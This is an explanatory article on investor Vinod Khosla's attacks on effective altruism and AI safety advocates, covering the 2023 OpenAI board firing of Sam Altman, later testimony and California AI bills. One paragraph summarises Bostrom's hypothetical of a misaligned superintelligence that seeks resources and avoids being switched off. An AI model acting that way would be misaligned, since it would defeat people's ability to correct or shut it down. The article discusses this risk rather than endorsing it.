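# Vinod Khosla's criticism of effective altruism and AI safety advocates

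## Khosla, effective altruism and the OpenAI board crisis of 2023

Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist whose firm, Khosla Ventures, was the first venture investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In November 2023 OpenAI's board of directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. Khosla blamed the firing on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members worry a great deal about advanced AI. In an opinion piece for The Information, a technology news site, Khosla called effective altruism the directors' "religion". He also criticizes AI safety advocates more broadly, meaning people who work or campaign to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. He thinks the risk of AI destroying humanity is tiny compared with the risk of losing the AI race to China.

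### Khosla and his stake

Khosla co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems in 1982, joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 1986 and started Khosla Ventures in 2004. Albergotti (2023), in *Vinod Khosla on how AI will ‘free humanity’*, counts Impossible Foods, Instacart and DoorDash among its successes. Khosla was interested in AI before OpenAI existed. He was stuck at home with a torn knee ligament in January 2012, irritated by doctors who disagreed about how to treat it, when he wrote an essay arguing that algorithms could do the job better.

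Khosla decided to back OpenAI in late 2018 and put in $50 million in 2019. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘He wanted to be CEO’*, the investment valued OpenAI at $1 billion, which implies a stake of 5%. It was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made in 40 years, and he sent his own fund's investors a letter of apology along with the news. He now says he was motivated more by China than by money. The Chinese company Baidu had opened an office near Google's headquarters and was recruiting engineers there, and he thought the West needed a second serious AI effort besides Google's. At least part of this explanation predates the board crisis. In March 2023 he told Albergotti that AI would help decide whether Western or Chinese values spread by 2050.

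By November 2023, Khosla had a stake worth billions in the company whose dispute he was commenting on. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and 5% of that is $4.3 billion, though later funding rounds will have diluted Khosla's share. Mathews (2023) pointed out in *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line* that the investors could have lost everything if Altman had stayed out and the staff had followed him, as nearly all of them threatened to.

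### Effective altruism and AI

Effective altruism (EA) has roots in an argument that the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, and Singer held that they have just as much reason to give up money that would save a child far away. Effective altruists then asked which use of the money saves the most lives. Charities varied enormously in how many lives they could save with the same money, so a lot of EA money has gone to things like malaria nets.

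The movement took shape around Oxford. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, began in 2009. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the number of hours in a working life, followed in 2011. Will MacAskill, who co-founded both, was then a doctoral student in philosophy. According to Quillette (2023), he emailed colleagues in October 2011 to ask for a better label than "do-gooder", and the group settled on "effective altruism" after brainstorming.

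Effective altruists became concerned with AI through the same reasoning that had led them to malaria nets. They commonly compare causes by how much is at stake, how few people are already working on them and how much difference extra effort would make. An existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, scores very high on the first criterion. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and vastly more if future generations are included. The risk from AI also scored high on the second criterion, because hardly anyone was working on it in the early 2010s.

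The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known version of this worry in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines that engineers build a system much more capable than people, but its goals differ somewhat from what they intended, a problem now known as misalignment. Whatever its goals are, the system will usually achieve more of them if it acquires resources and avoids being switched off, so it may come into conflict with humans without bearing them any ill will.

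Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds Open Philanthropy, an EA-aligned foundation. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* identified it in 2023 as the biggest funder of AI safety work. In 2025 the investor David Sacks accused the foundation of buying a global publicity campaign against AI with "propaganda money" (Fortune, 2025). The foundation replied that it wanted both to manage AI's risks and to realize its benefits.

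Some effective altruists care little about AI, and many people who fear it have no connection to the movement. Obsolete notes, for example, that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking both worried about superintelligent machines.

Effective altruism's reputation was already damaged when the OpenAI crisis began. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been the movement's most famous donor and, until 2019, a trustee of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism. A jury convicted him of fraud two weeks before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

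### How OpenAI was governed

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than donations would cover. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a subsidiary that could take investors' money but that the nonprofit's board would control.

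When it announced the subsidiary, OpenAI (2019) said that investors could earn a return up to a cap and that everything above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so Khosla Ventures' $50 million could have returned at most $5 billion. Each investor also signed an agreement that OpenAI's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put warnings about this in big purple boxes at the front of the paperwork. It also told investors that it might merge with another organization that shared its values, and pay them nothing, if this would avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritize. In the announcement, OpenAI thanked Khosla Ventures for being a "mission-aligned" investor.

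Four years later the arrangement was still in place, though investors had put in much more money. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board, which answered to no shareholder and recognized a primary duty to humanity (Fortune, 2023). Directors could not hold a financial interest in OpenAI. The investor documents that Fortune (2023) reviewed seemed to lack even a "key man" clause, a common term that protects investors if a particular executive leaves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, to whom the Not For Private Gain campaign later appealed, oversaw the nonprofit, but their job was to protect its charitable mission. If the board thought that the mission required firing a popular chief executive, investors could do little except try to change its mind.

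Khosla seems to have given this structure little thought. He said on stage in December 2023 that it had made OpenAI "almost impossible to diligence", or vet as investors normally would. He admitted to The Information that he had invested without discussing or considering the nonprofit board's power over the business. "I probably should have worried about it," he said. "But I didn't." He was close to Altman and saw no danger.

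Shortly before the crisis, Khosla had been dismissive of concerns about corporate structure. Semafor, the news site that had published Albergotti's interview, quoted him as saying at an unnamed AI conference that people "get hung up on structure". The conference was probably the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in San Francisco. Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* (2023) dates his appearance there to 15 November 2023, two days before the board used the power that OpenAI's structure gave it. The identification is inferred from the timing, because the summary of his session in Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023) covers China, open-source AI and free AI doctors, but not corporate structure. The remark is consistent with his March interview. When Albergotti raised Elon Musk's criticism of OpenAI's move away from being a pure nonprofit, Khosla answered that Altman cared about the mission and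 needed a lot more money.

### The six directors

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McCauley joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, according to their article *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024).

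During the crisis, Semafor reported that Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo all had "deep ties" to effective altruism and that Sutskever's views were broadly sympathetic to it. Obsolete checked the claim for each person and found only half of it accurate.

Toner and McCauley have extensive connections to effective altruism. Columbia Journalism Review, summarizing the press coverage, noted that Toner is seen as a leading figure in the movement. Obsolete found 87 mentions of Toner on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo, though forum mentions are a crude measure.

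The case that D'Angelo was an effective altruist was weak in other ways too. Semafor noted that he had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. It also asserted, without linking to a source, that he had voiced EA-like concerns about AI. The first two facts show that he knows a major EA donor, as do many people in Silicon Valley. None of the long-time effective altruists Obsolete asked thought he was one.

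The only evidence of Sutskever's ties to EA was that he took the dangers of AI seriously. By that test Altman would also count, since in May 2023 he signed a public statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a risk to reduce. Semafor did not list Altman or Brockman among the directors with EA ties, and Obsolete offered no evidence that either had any. OpenAI had made the opposite error before the firing when it said that none of its directors were effective altruists, which was not credible given what is known about Toner and McCauley.

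Two of the six directors had documented ties to effective altruism, or two of the four who remained after Altman and Brockman were out. The movement was already represented on the board in 2019. The announcement that welcomed Khosla Ventures that year listed five of the six directors from 2023, including McCauley, as well as Holden Karnofsky, who later became Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy. An investor who disliked having effective altruists on boards could have objected then.

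### From 17 to 21 November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board announced that Altman was leaving both his job and his board seat. It wrote in its public notice (OpenAI, 2023) that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job, and that it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". The notice gave no example of his lack of candour and did not mention a safety dispute. People have argued ever since about why the directors acted.

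Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, reportedly learned of the firing one minute before the public did. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee, and he resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported that day.

Over the weekend, investors and employees pressed for Altman's return. Khosla also called for it publicly, though he later told Rajvanshi (2024), in *Why Vinod Khosla Is All In on AI*, that he did not think he was "the pivotal person". The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as a second interim chief executive.

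On Monday Sutskever broke with the rest of the board's majority. He wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the decision, then signed a staff letter demanding that the board resign. One of the letter's complaints, according to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, was that directors had suggested that destroying the company could be "consistent with its mission". Under the 2019 terms a director could at least hold that position, even if it would sound deranged to most investors, because the board's duty was to the mission and the company was a means to it. But the employees had more immediate power than the board, because a laboratory without staff is not worth controlling. Their planned share sale was also in jeopardy.

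Altman returned four days after he was fired. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined as the other new director, and Microsoft got an observer's seat. Altman rejoined the board only later (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

On paper, the nonprofit is still in charge. It has been called the OpenAI Foundation since a reorganization in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints and can replace every director of the for-profit company, and it held 26% of the company's shares when the reorganization closed. Altman and D'Angelo sit on the Foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined them in September 2026. But critics complain in *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) that nine of the board's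 eleven members are also directors of the company they are supposed to oversee.

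## What Khosla says against effective altruists and safety advocates

Khosla first attacked OpenAI's directors in an op-ed in The Information, "OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence". It appeared while Altman was still out of a job, and a photo caption calls him the "former CEO". By 20 November 2023 the discussion site Slashdot had posted a long extract, and some of its users accused Khosla of protecting his money. He has since repeated his charge against the board in harsher words and made a related one against politicians who want to regulate AI.

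### From "religion" to "religious bigots"

In the extract that Slashdot posted as *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, Khosla wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed the benefits of AI. The word "misapplication" leaves room for people who apply effective altruism well, but the rest of the piece is harsher. He wrote that "fancy titles" can give people a false sense that they understand innovation, citing Toner's title at Georgetown without naming her. He also complained of "academic talk of nonsensical existential risk".

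He returned to the subject on 12 December 2023, at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. According to Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla*, he blamed "misinformed board members applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". He thought OpenAI was much better off than a month earlier. He called the danger of sentient AI, by which he meant an independent and malevolent machine, "sort of not worthy of a conversation". Reid Hoffman, another early OpenAI investor, spoke the same day and called the firing "a failure of board governance". Hoffman was about as critical of the board as Khosla, but he did not mention religion in the remarks that Robison quoted.

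Khosla's harshest criticism came in an interview with TIME in August 2024, which the magazine published on 22 September. He told Rajvanshi that OpenAI had needed to get rid of the "nuts" from effective altruism, "who were really just religious bigots". This accuses them of intolerance, which is worse than being wrong about AI, but Khosla gave no example in the published interview. The comment is his last known remark about effective altruists by name.

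Khosla also uses the word "religion" for people who aren't effective altruists. After Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna spoke about AI at Stanford on 20 February 2026, he responded on X that "morons" like them would stop the good AI can do "to protect their religion". He also called them socialists in the post, which the American Bazaar quoted. Parwaz Radio's *‘Bad outcomes’* reports that the two politicians had talked mainly about jobs, inequality and the power of large technology firms. Khosla seems to use "religion" for any conviction that he thinks people no longer adjust to evidence. If so, we can learn little about effective altruism in particular from his use of the word.

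### The argument about founders and boards

Underneath the insults there is an argument about who should control a company like OpenAI. Khosla has not set it out in steps, but the op-ed supplies most of the material. He added more in a 13,150-word essay of 2024, which Khosla Ventures published as *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*. In its strongest form the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Founders who take large risks are responsible for most of the progress in human life, and good founders do far more good than bad ones do harm.
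2. Directors who have never built a company are poor judges of those risks.
3. Directors with a fixed belief that AI may cause extinction are worse judges still, because they will give up almost any benefit to avoid it.
4. When they hold a founder back, the cost falls on people who would otherwise have had free doctors and tutors.

It would follow that directors of this kind should not have had the power to remove Altman.

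Khosla's claim about founders is a natural one for a venture capitalist. A fund can lose only what it invests in a bad founder, while a good founder may return the money a hundred times over. The fund should therefore back many risky people and accept the failures. But the public's losses are not limited to what the fund invested. Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, and when it collapsed, about $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. Khosla's argument works only if the harm a bad founder can do is small relative to the gains, and people who worry about extinction deny this in the case of AI.

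Khosla also argues from history. In the op-ed he compares AI to the steam engine, saying that AI will multiply expertise as the engine multiplied muscle power, and he calls risky vision "the sole lever" by which life has ever improved. But in the essay he says that AI is probably different in kind from the microprocessor, the internet and the mobile phone. If he is right, the good record of the people who built those technologies is weaker evidence about AI.

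The complaint about inexperience fits only one of the four directors who fired Altman: Toner, whose title Khosla picked out. D'Angelo and McCauley were entrepreneurs, and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI. Deferring to the founders would not have settled the matter either, because they disagreed. Sutskever voted to remove Altman, and Brockman resigned in protest. Khosla's criticism is stronger if he means that the directors carried out the firing badly. They gave the public no clear reason and provoked a revolt by nearly all of the staff. More experienced directors might have foreseen the revolt.

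In his essay, Khosla responds to the worry that the chief executives of AI companies will become too powerful by saying they are at least preferable to Xi Jinping, because they have "shareholders and boards to report to". This is awkward because OpenAI's board had held its chief executive to account less than a year before, and Khosla had called for his return. He could reasonably answer that he meant ordinary boards, which shareholders can replace, whereas OpenAI's directors answered only to a mission. But Khosla Ventures had accepted that arrangement in writing when it invested.

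In criticizing fixed belief, Khosla has identified a real weakness in a style of reasoning that is common in the movement, whether or not the directors reasoned that way in November 2023. A director who took expected-value sums literally, counting 8,000 lives saved for every one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction, could justify wrecking an $86 billion company to reduce the risk very slightly, and no news about the company's products would change their mind. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and effective altruists argue about it among themselves. But believing that a risk is high is dogmatic only if the believer would not revise the estimate, and the same standard applies to an investor who thinks the risk is not worth discussing.

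Safety advocates should find the appeal to patients and pupils the hardest part of Khosla's argument to dismiss. His essay cites research published about twenty years ago in the medical journal The Lancet, which covered the 42 countries with 90% of the world's child deaths. It found that better primary care could prevent 63% of those deaths, or about six million a year. Khosla asks whether we should worry about a remote chance that AI kills six million people or about the certainty that six million children die every year.

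His figure is out of date. The United Nations estimates that about 4.9 million children under five died of all causes in 2022, and an AI doctor can't supply vaccines or clean water. Even a much smaller number would matter, though. If AI medicine could prevent 600,000 deaths a year, a tenth of Khosla's figure, and a fight in OpenAI's boardroom delayed it by a month, 50,000 more people would die. By the same arithmetic, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 160,000. The argument about patients therefore holds only if the risk of extinction, or the board's ability to reduce it, is very small.

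The argument is also typical of effective altruism. Khosla compares two causes by the number of lives at stake and asks his readers to put feeling aside and choose the larger. The diseases he lists include malaria, a standard EA cause.

### SB 1047 and Senator Wiener

In 2024 Khosla made a similar complaint about a legislator's competence. That February, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill SB 1047, which applied to developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train (Goldman, 2024). These companies would have had to test whether a model could enable attacks on public infrastructure or very damaging cyberattacks (The Markup, 2024), put safeguards in place to prevent such harm, and submit to audits. A state board would have overseen the companies. The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers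 and startups.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener's office focused on the dangers of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, automated crime, and chemical, nuclear and biological weapons rather than malevolent machines. Khosla regards cyberwar and biological warfare as more serious risks than sentient AI.

SB 1047 would have been a better example than most for Khosla to use of effective altruists and their allies influencing the law. AI safety groups co-sponsored the bill, and Goldman reported on its supporters' ties to the movement. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which many effective altruists read, traced part of the bill's origin to an acquaintance of the blog's author who went to Wiener's office and argued for taking AI risk seriously.

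The state Senate had approved the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, but it divided both AI researchers and the industry. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), their main objection was that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI, not how models are developed. Other critics worried that the bill would hurt developers who release their models openly. OpenAI also argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security.

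Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). He was partly objecting that the bill would protect people too little, although he also shared the industry's concern about innovation. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

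Khosla's best-known comment on the affair came about a month later, when the bill was already dead. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco, he called Wiener "clueless" about AI's dangers to national security. *Khosla attacks AI Bill Author*, an item in the newsletter Founders' Daily Briefing, reports that Khosla praised Wiener's work on housing but argued that a state legislator lacks the expertise to deal with global risks. Wiener called the remarks arrogant and replied that he had worked with experts such as Hinton in drafting the bill. Hinton publicly supported the bill, but his exact part in drafting it is uncertain because the newsletter only paraphrases Wiener's reply.

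Khosla's point has some merit, since national security is mainly a federal job and companies would struggle if fifty states each wrote their own rules for the same models. But Congress had passed no comparable law, so rejecting the state bill meant, in practice, having no law. Wiener lacked expertise in national security, but so did most people who had opinions on SB 1047, including venture capitalists, and he had at least consulted people who knew the technology.

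After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the most advanced models. Senator Scott Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. It took effect in January 2026. According to Route Fifty, the law requires large AI companies to disclose how they handle safety and security, report any incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener's office said it turns the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. SB 53 kept CalCompute from the first bill but dropped the state board, and Wiener calls the result a "transparency bill".

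### What Khosla supports

Khosla supports safety research and wants much more public funding for it. He told Rajvanshi that safety should be "the principal area" for national research funding in universities. In his essay, he calls heavy investment in AI safety "crucial" and says the federal government should spend more on it. According to an attendee's account of his talk at Disrupt, Yatta's *TechCrunch Disrupt 2024 highlights* (2024), he agreed that safety needs attention, as one existential risk among many.

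He is also willing to learn from people whose conclusions he rejects. In the essay he discusses Hinton's and Bengio's warnings at some length, and he cites the safety researchers Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano as evidence that people can keep AI under control. In the interview where he called OpenAI's former directors bigots, he also cited a paper on explainability (understanding why a model does what it does) from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival with its own ties to effective altruism. His objection is to advocates who want the power to act on their worries by stopping or slowing development.

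He accepts some regulation too. He told Rajvanshi that "how much, and when, are critical nuances", and in the essay he says governments should constrain some uses of AI. He thinks international treaties are pointless because no one could verify compliance, and that Europe has regulated itself out of the technology. But he called President Biden's executive order of October 2023 "reasonably balanced". The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the federal government. In March 2026 Khosla told Fortune (2026) that he "mostly" agreed with Trump's approach to AI, though not with most of his other policies. "We have to win that race," he said of competition with China.

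One of Khosla's proposals overlaps with SB 1047, the bill whose author he called clueless. He writes that the government should require features like "off switches", after appropriate research and testing. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely before they began training it. Khosla may think that California was the wrong government to impose this, or that 2024 was too early. Either would be a disagreement about jurisdiction or timing rather than one between reason and religion.

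Khosla disagrees with the safety advocates mainly about timing. He admits that explainability is "nowhere near where we need to be" and expects it to improve over the next decade. He has invested in one possible solution, a British startup called Symbolica AI that is trying to build models whose reasoning people can follow. But he thinks that demanding full explainability before companies deploy their models "would be going too far", and he trusts the major developers to pay attention to safety in the meantime. He is therefore willing to let companies spend years deploying powerful systems that nobody fully understands, which is sensible if the danger during those years is as small as he thinks.

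## Did a creed drive the OpenAI board?

Khosla claims that effective altruism is a religion and that it moved the directors to fire Altman. When he first said so, they had explained almost nothing about their decision. Much more has come out since, largely because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, and most of the people involved in the firing then had to testify.

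### The case for distrust

The board's public notice accused Altman of a lack of candour, and the directors who left have kept to that explanation. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner told the Wall Street Journal three weeks after the firing that the dispute was about trust, not AI safety. Toner said the directors had wanted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", and she denied on X that they had meant to slow the company down. Robison quoted Khosla's "religion" line in the same article, but Toner was answering "speculation" in general and did not name him.

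Business Insider reported that she and McCauley stood by the decision in their May 2024 Economist article and cited senior OpenAI leaders who had described a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the previous directors' decision was caused by a loss of trust in Altman, not by worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

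OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Both groups of directors also had motives to leave safety out of their accounts. The new directors needed to reassure the company, and the old ones did not want to look like zealots. But the two groups have disagreed in public about much else, so their agreement on this point is some evidence for it.

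Sutskever has given the most detailed account of the distrust. He testified in October 2025 that he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. One of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him to prepare the memo. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He did not send Altman the memo because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

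He confirmed the memo at the trial in May 2026. Toner, who also testified, by video, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

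KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims against OpenAI. But the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict does not show whether the directors were right about Altman.

Some of the directors' evidence was weak. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he did not check several of her stories with the people they concerned, including one about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before an internal safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had supported it. He called the directors' process "rushed" and blamed their inexperience "in board matters". This supports Khosla's complaint about inexperienced directors better than anything in his op-ed does, but it has little to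 do with religion.

### The case for a creed

Safety does come up in the testimony, more than the WilmerHale summary would lead one to expect. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts from McCauley's deposition, in which she agreed that six complaints about Altman had contributed to the decision:

- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
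- He misinformed the directors about whether the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a safety review.
- He did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release.
- He falsely claimed that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board.
- He misreported the legal department's advice on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.

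Four of the six incidents concern safety. They are compatible with WilmerHale's finding if the directors minded being misled about the safety reviews more than they feared the products. But people who join a board to guard against dangerous AI will mind a false statement about a safety review more than most directors would, so effective altruism, or concern about AI more generally, probably affected how much these incidents mattered to Toner and McCauley.

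The creed may also have affected whom board members wanted as colleagues. According to Heath, the candidates for the safety seat included Paul Christiano, Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Toner testified that Altman generally preferred people with a commercial startup background and contributed to a deadlock.

The dispute looks like a fight over control of the board as much as over belief. The board was split evenly between executives and independent directors, so every seat mattered. By Toner's account, Altman and Brockman had tried to ease D'Angelo out in April 2023, giving reasons she considered excuses. That October, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed her removal with Altman and at one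 point supported it. Toner therefore had reasons to oppose Altman that had nothing to do with effective altruism, including keeping her own seat.

The best-known evidence for Khosla's view is Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever confirmed under oath that she said this. After the firing, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her wording as even blunter. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI wasn't in them.

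OpenAI's 2019 terms allowed a director to take Toner's view, but the directors did not act on it. Marcus points out in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that they gave up their seats and brought Altman back rather than let the company fall apart. People who believed that OpenAI's survival threatened humanity would have held out.

The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, would probably have run the combined company. OpenAI's lawyer used Sutskever's deposition to draw attention to the personal connections. Toner and Holden Karnofsky had both been associated with Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is also at Anthropic. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Sutskever said Toner had suggested the merger, which she has publicly disputed.

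The merger talks with Anthropic began after the firing, so they are poor evidence of why it happened. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes Toner's testimony that putting Amodei in charge was "worth considering among our set of difficult options". The executives were threatening to resign at the time, so the directors needed someone who could run the company. That they considered Amodei does suggest they trusted him, although OpenAI had told investors in 2019 that a merger was possible.

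On balance, distrust of Altman explains the firing much better than a creed does. Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes, so they also needed D'Angelo, whose links to effective altruism are weak, and Sutskever. Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). By Toner's account, he approached her. Khosla is right that the movement's presence on the board made a difference, because Altman would almost certainly have kept his job if two of his allies had held those seats. But this does not show that the directors acted on faith.

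### Is effective altruism a religion?

Toner had responded to a milder version of Khosla's charge nine years before his op-ed. In her 2014 EA Forum post, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, she argued that effective altruism only asks how to do the most good with the resources one has, whereas feminism and secularism are answers to questions. She described the causes that members favour as "best guesses" that they should drop if better evidence comes along. She wanted members to stop calling themselves "effective altruists" and to sincerely hope that outsiders would persuade them that some other cause was better.

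One reader who admired the post thought it described what the movement "aspires to be" more than what it is. In the comments, its author accepted that the movement also has a shared method, which includes treating everyone's interests as roughly equal. Fodor (2019) went further in *Effective altruism is an ideology, not (just) a question*. He compared the movement's case for AI safety with similar arguments for other neglected causes and concluded that AI safety came out ahead partly because of ideological preferences, not on evidence alone.

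Even if Fodor is right, an ideology is not necessarily a religion. Khosla has never explained what he means by "religion," and the charge is much stronger on some readings than on others.

If Khosla means belief without evidence, his criticism fails for the half of the movement that works on global health. GiveWell, which recommends charities to many effective altruists, revises its list as studies come in. The claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction is harder to test, because nobody can run a trial of it. When Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the case for worrying rested mostly on theoretical arguments like Bostrom's. But an argument is still a kind of evidence, and people can find flaws in it.

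Khosla's charge is strongest if he means a tight community with its own norms. Effective altruists have a pledge, a forum, a careers service and one dominant funder. Many of them work, live and marry within the movement, as the links between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic illustrate. People who owe their job and most of their friends to a movement may find it hard to say that its main cause is a mistake, and agreement among a hundred members may reflect far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. But Silicon Valley's investors and founders have the same problem. McCauley testified that she had doubts about Bret Taylor as a director because he had known Altman for a long time.

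The remaining possibility is prophecy, and some people who worry about AI do talk as if they were foretelling the end of the world. Amodei concedes this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay in which he warns against thinking about AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way". He complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the loudest, using language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He also thinks people who consider catastrophe inevitable have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof.

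Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has his own reasons to distance himself from people who want to stop it. He also concedes only part of the charge. He says that many people have thought soberly about these risks for years, calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability" and finds it absurd to shrug the danger off. He objects to a way of thinking that he doesn't attribute to effective altruists in particular. He criticizes optimists for it too, adding in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of doom. That criticism could also apply to Khosla, who foresees free doctors and tutors for everyone.

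Predicting that the world may end is not religious in itself, and physicists did it when they warned about nuclear war. Most effective altruists who worry about AI put a probability on catastrophe, often a fairly low one, and spend money trying to reduce it, which would make no sense if they thought catastrophe was inevitable.

Defenders of the movement have said surprisingly little about religion since the crisis. The best reply comes from Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a popular newsletter on effective altruism. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, asked him about the accusation that the movement had become quasi-religious. Adelstein laughed and said he would like to see the cult "dedicated to doing altruism effectively and saving 50,000 lives a year". It's a good joke but a weak argument, because many religions run hospitals. He was more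 convincing about the movement's rich donors, saying that the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

### Faith, money and truth

Adelstein's point applies to religion as well as money, because the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the big bang theory in 1931, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it seemed to him to imply a creator. Astronomical observations later showed that Lemaître was right about the early universe. Even if Khosla is correct about every social fact in his charge, that does not change how large the risk from AI is.

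The origin of a belief does matter when we have to take someone's word for it. A layman who can't follow the technical arguments should give less weight to agreement among people who all learned those arguments from each other, and to the opinion of someone who stands to make billions if one side is right.

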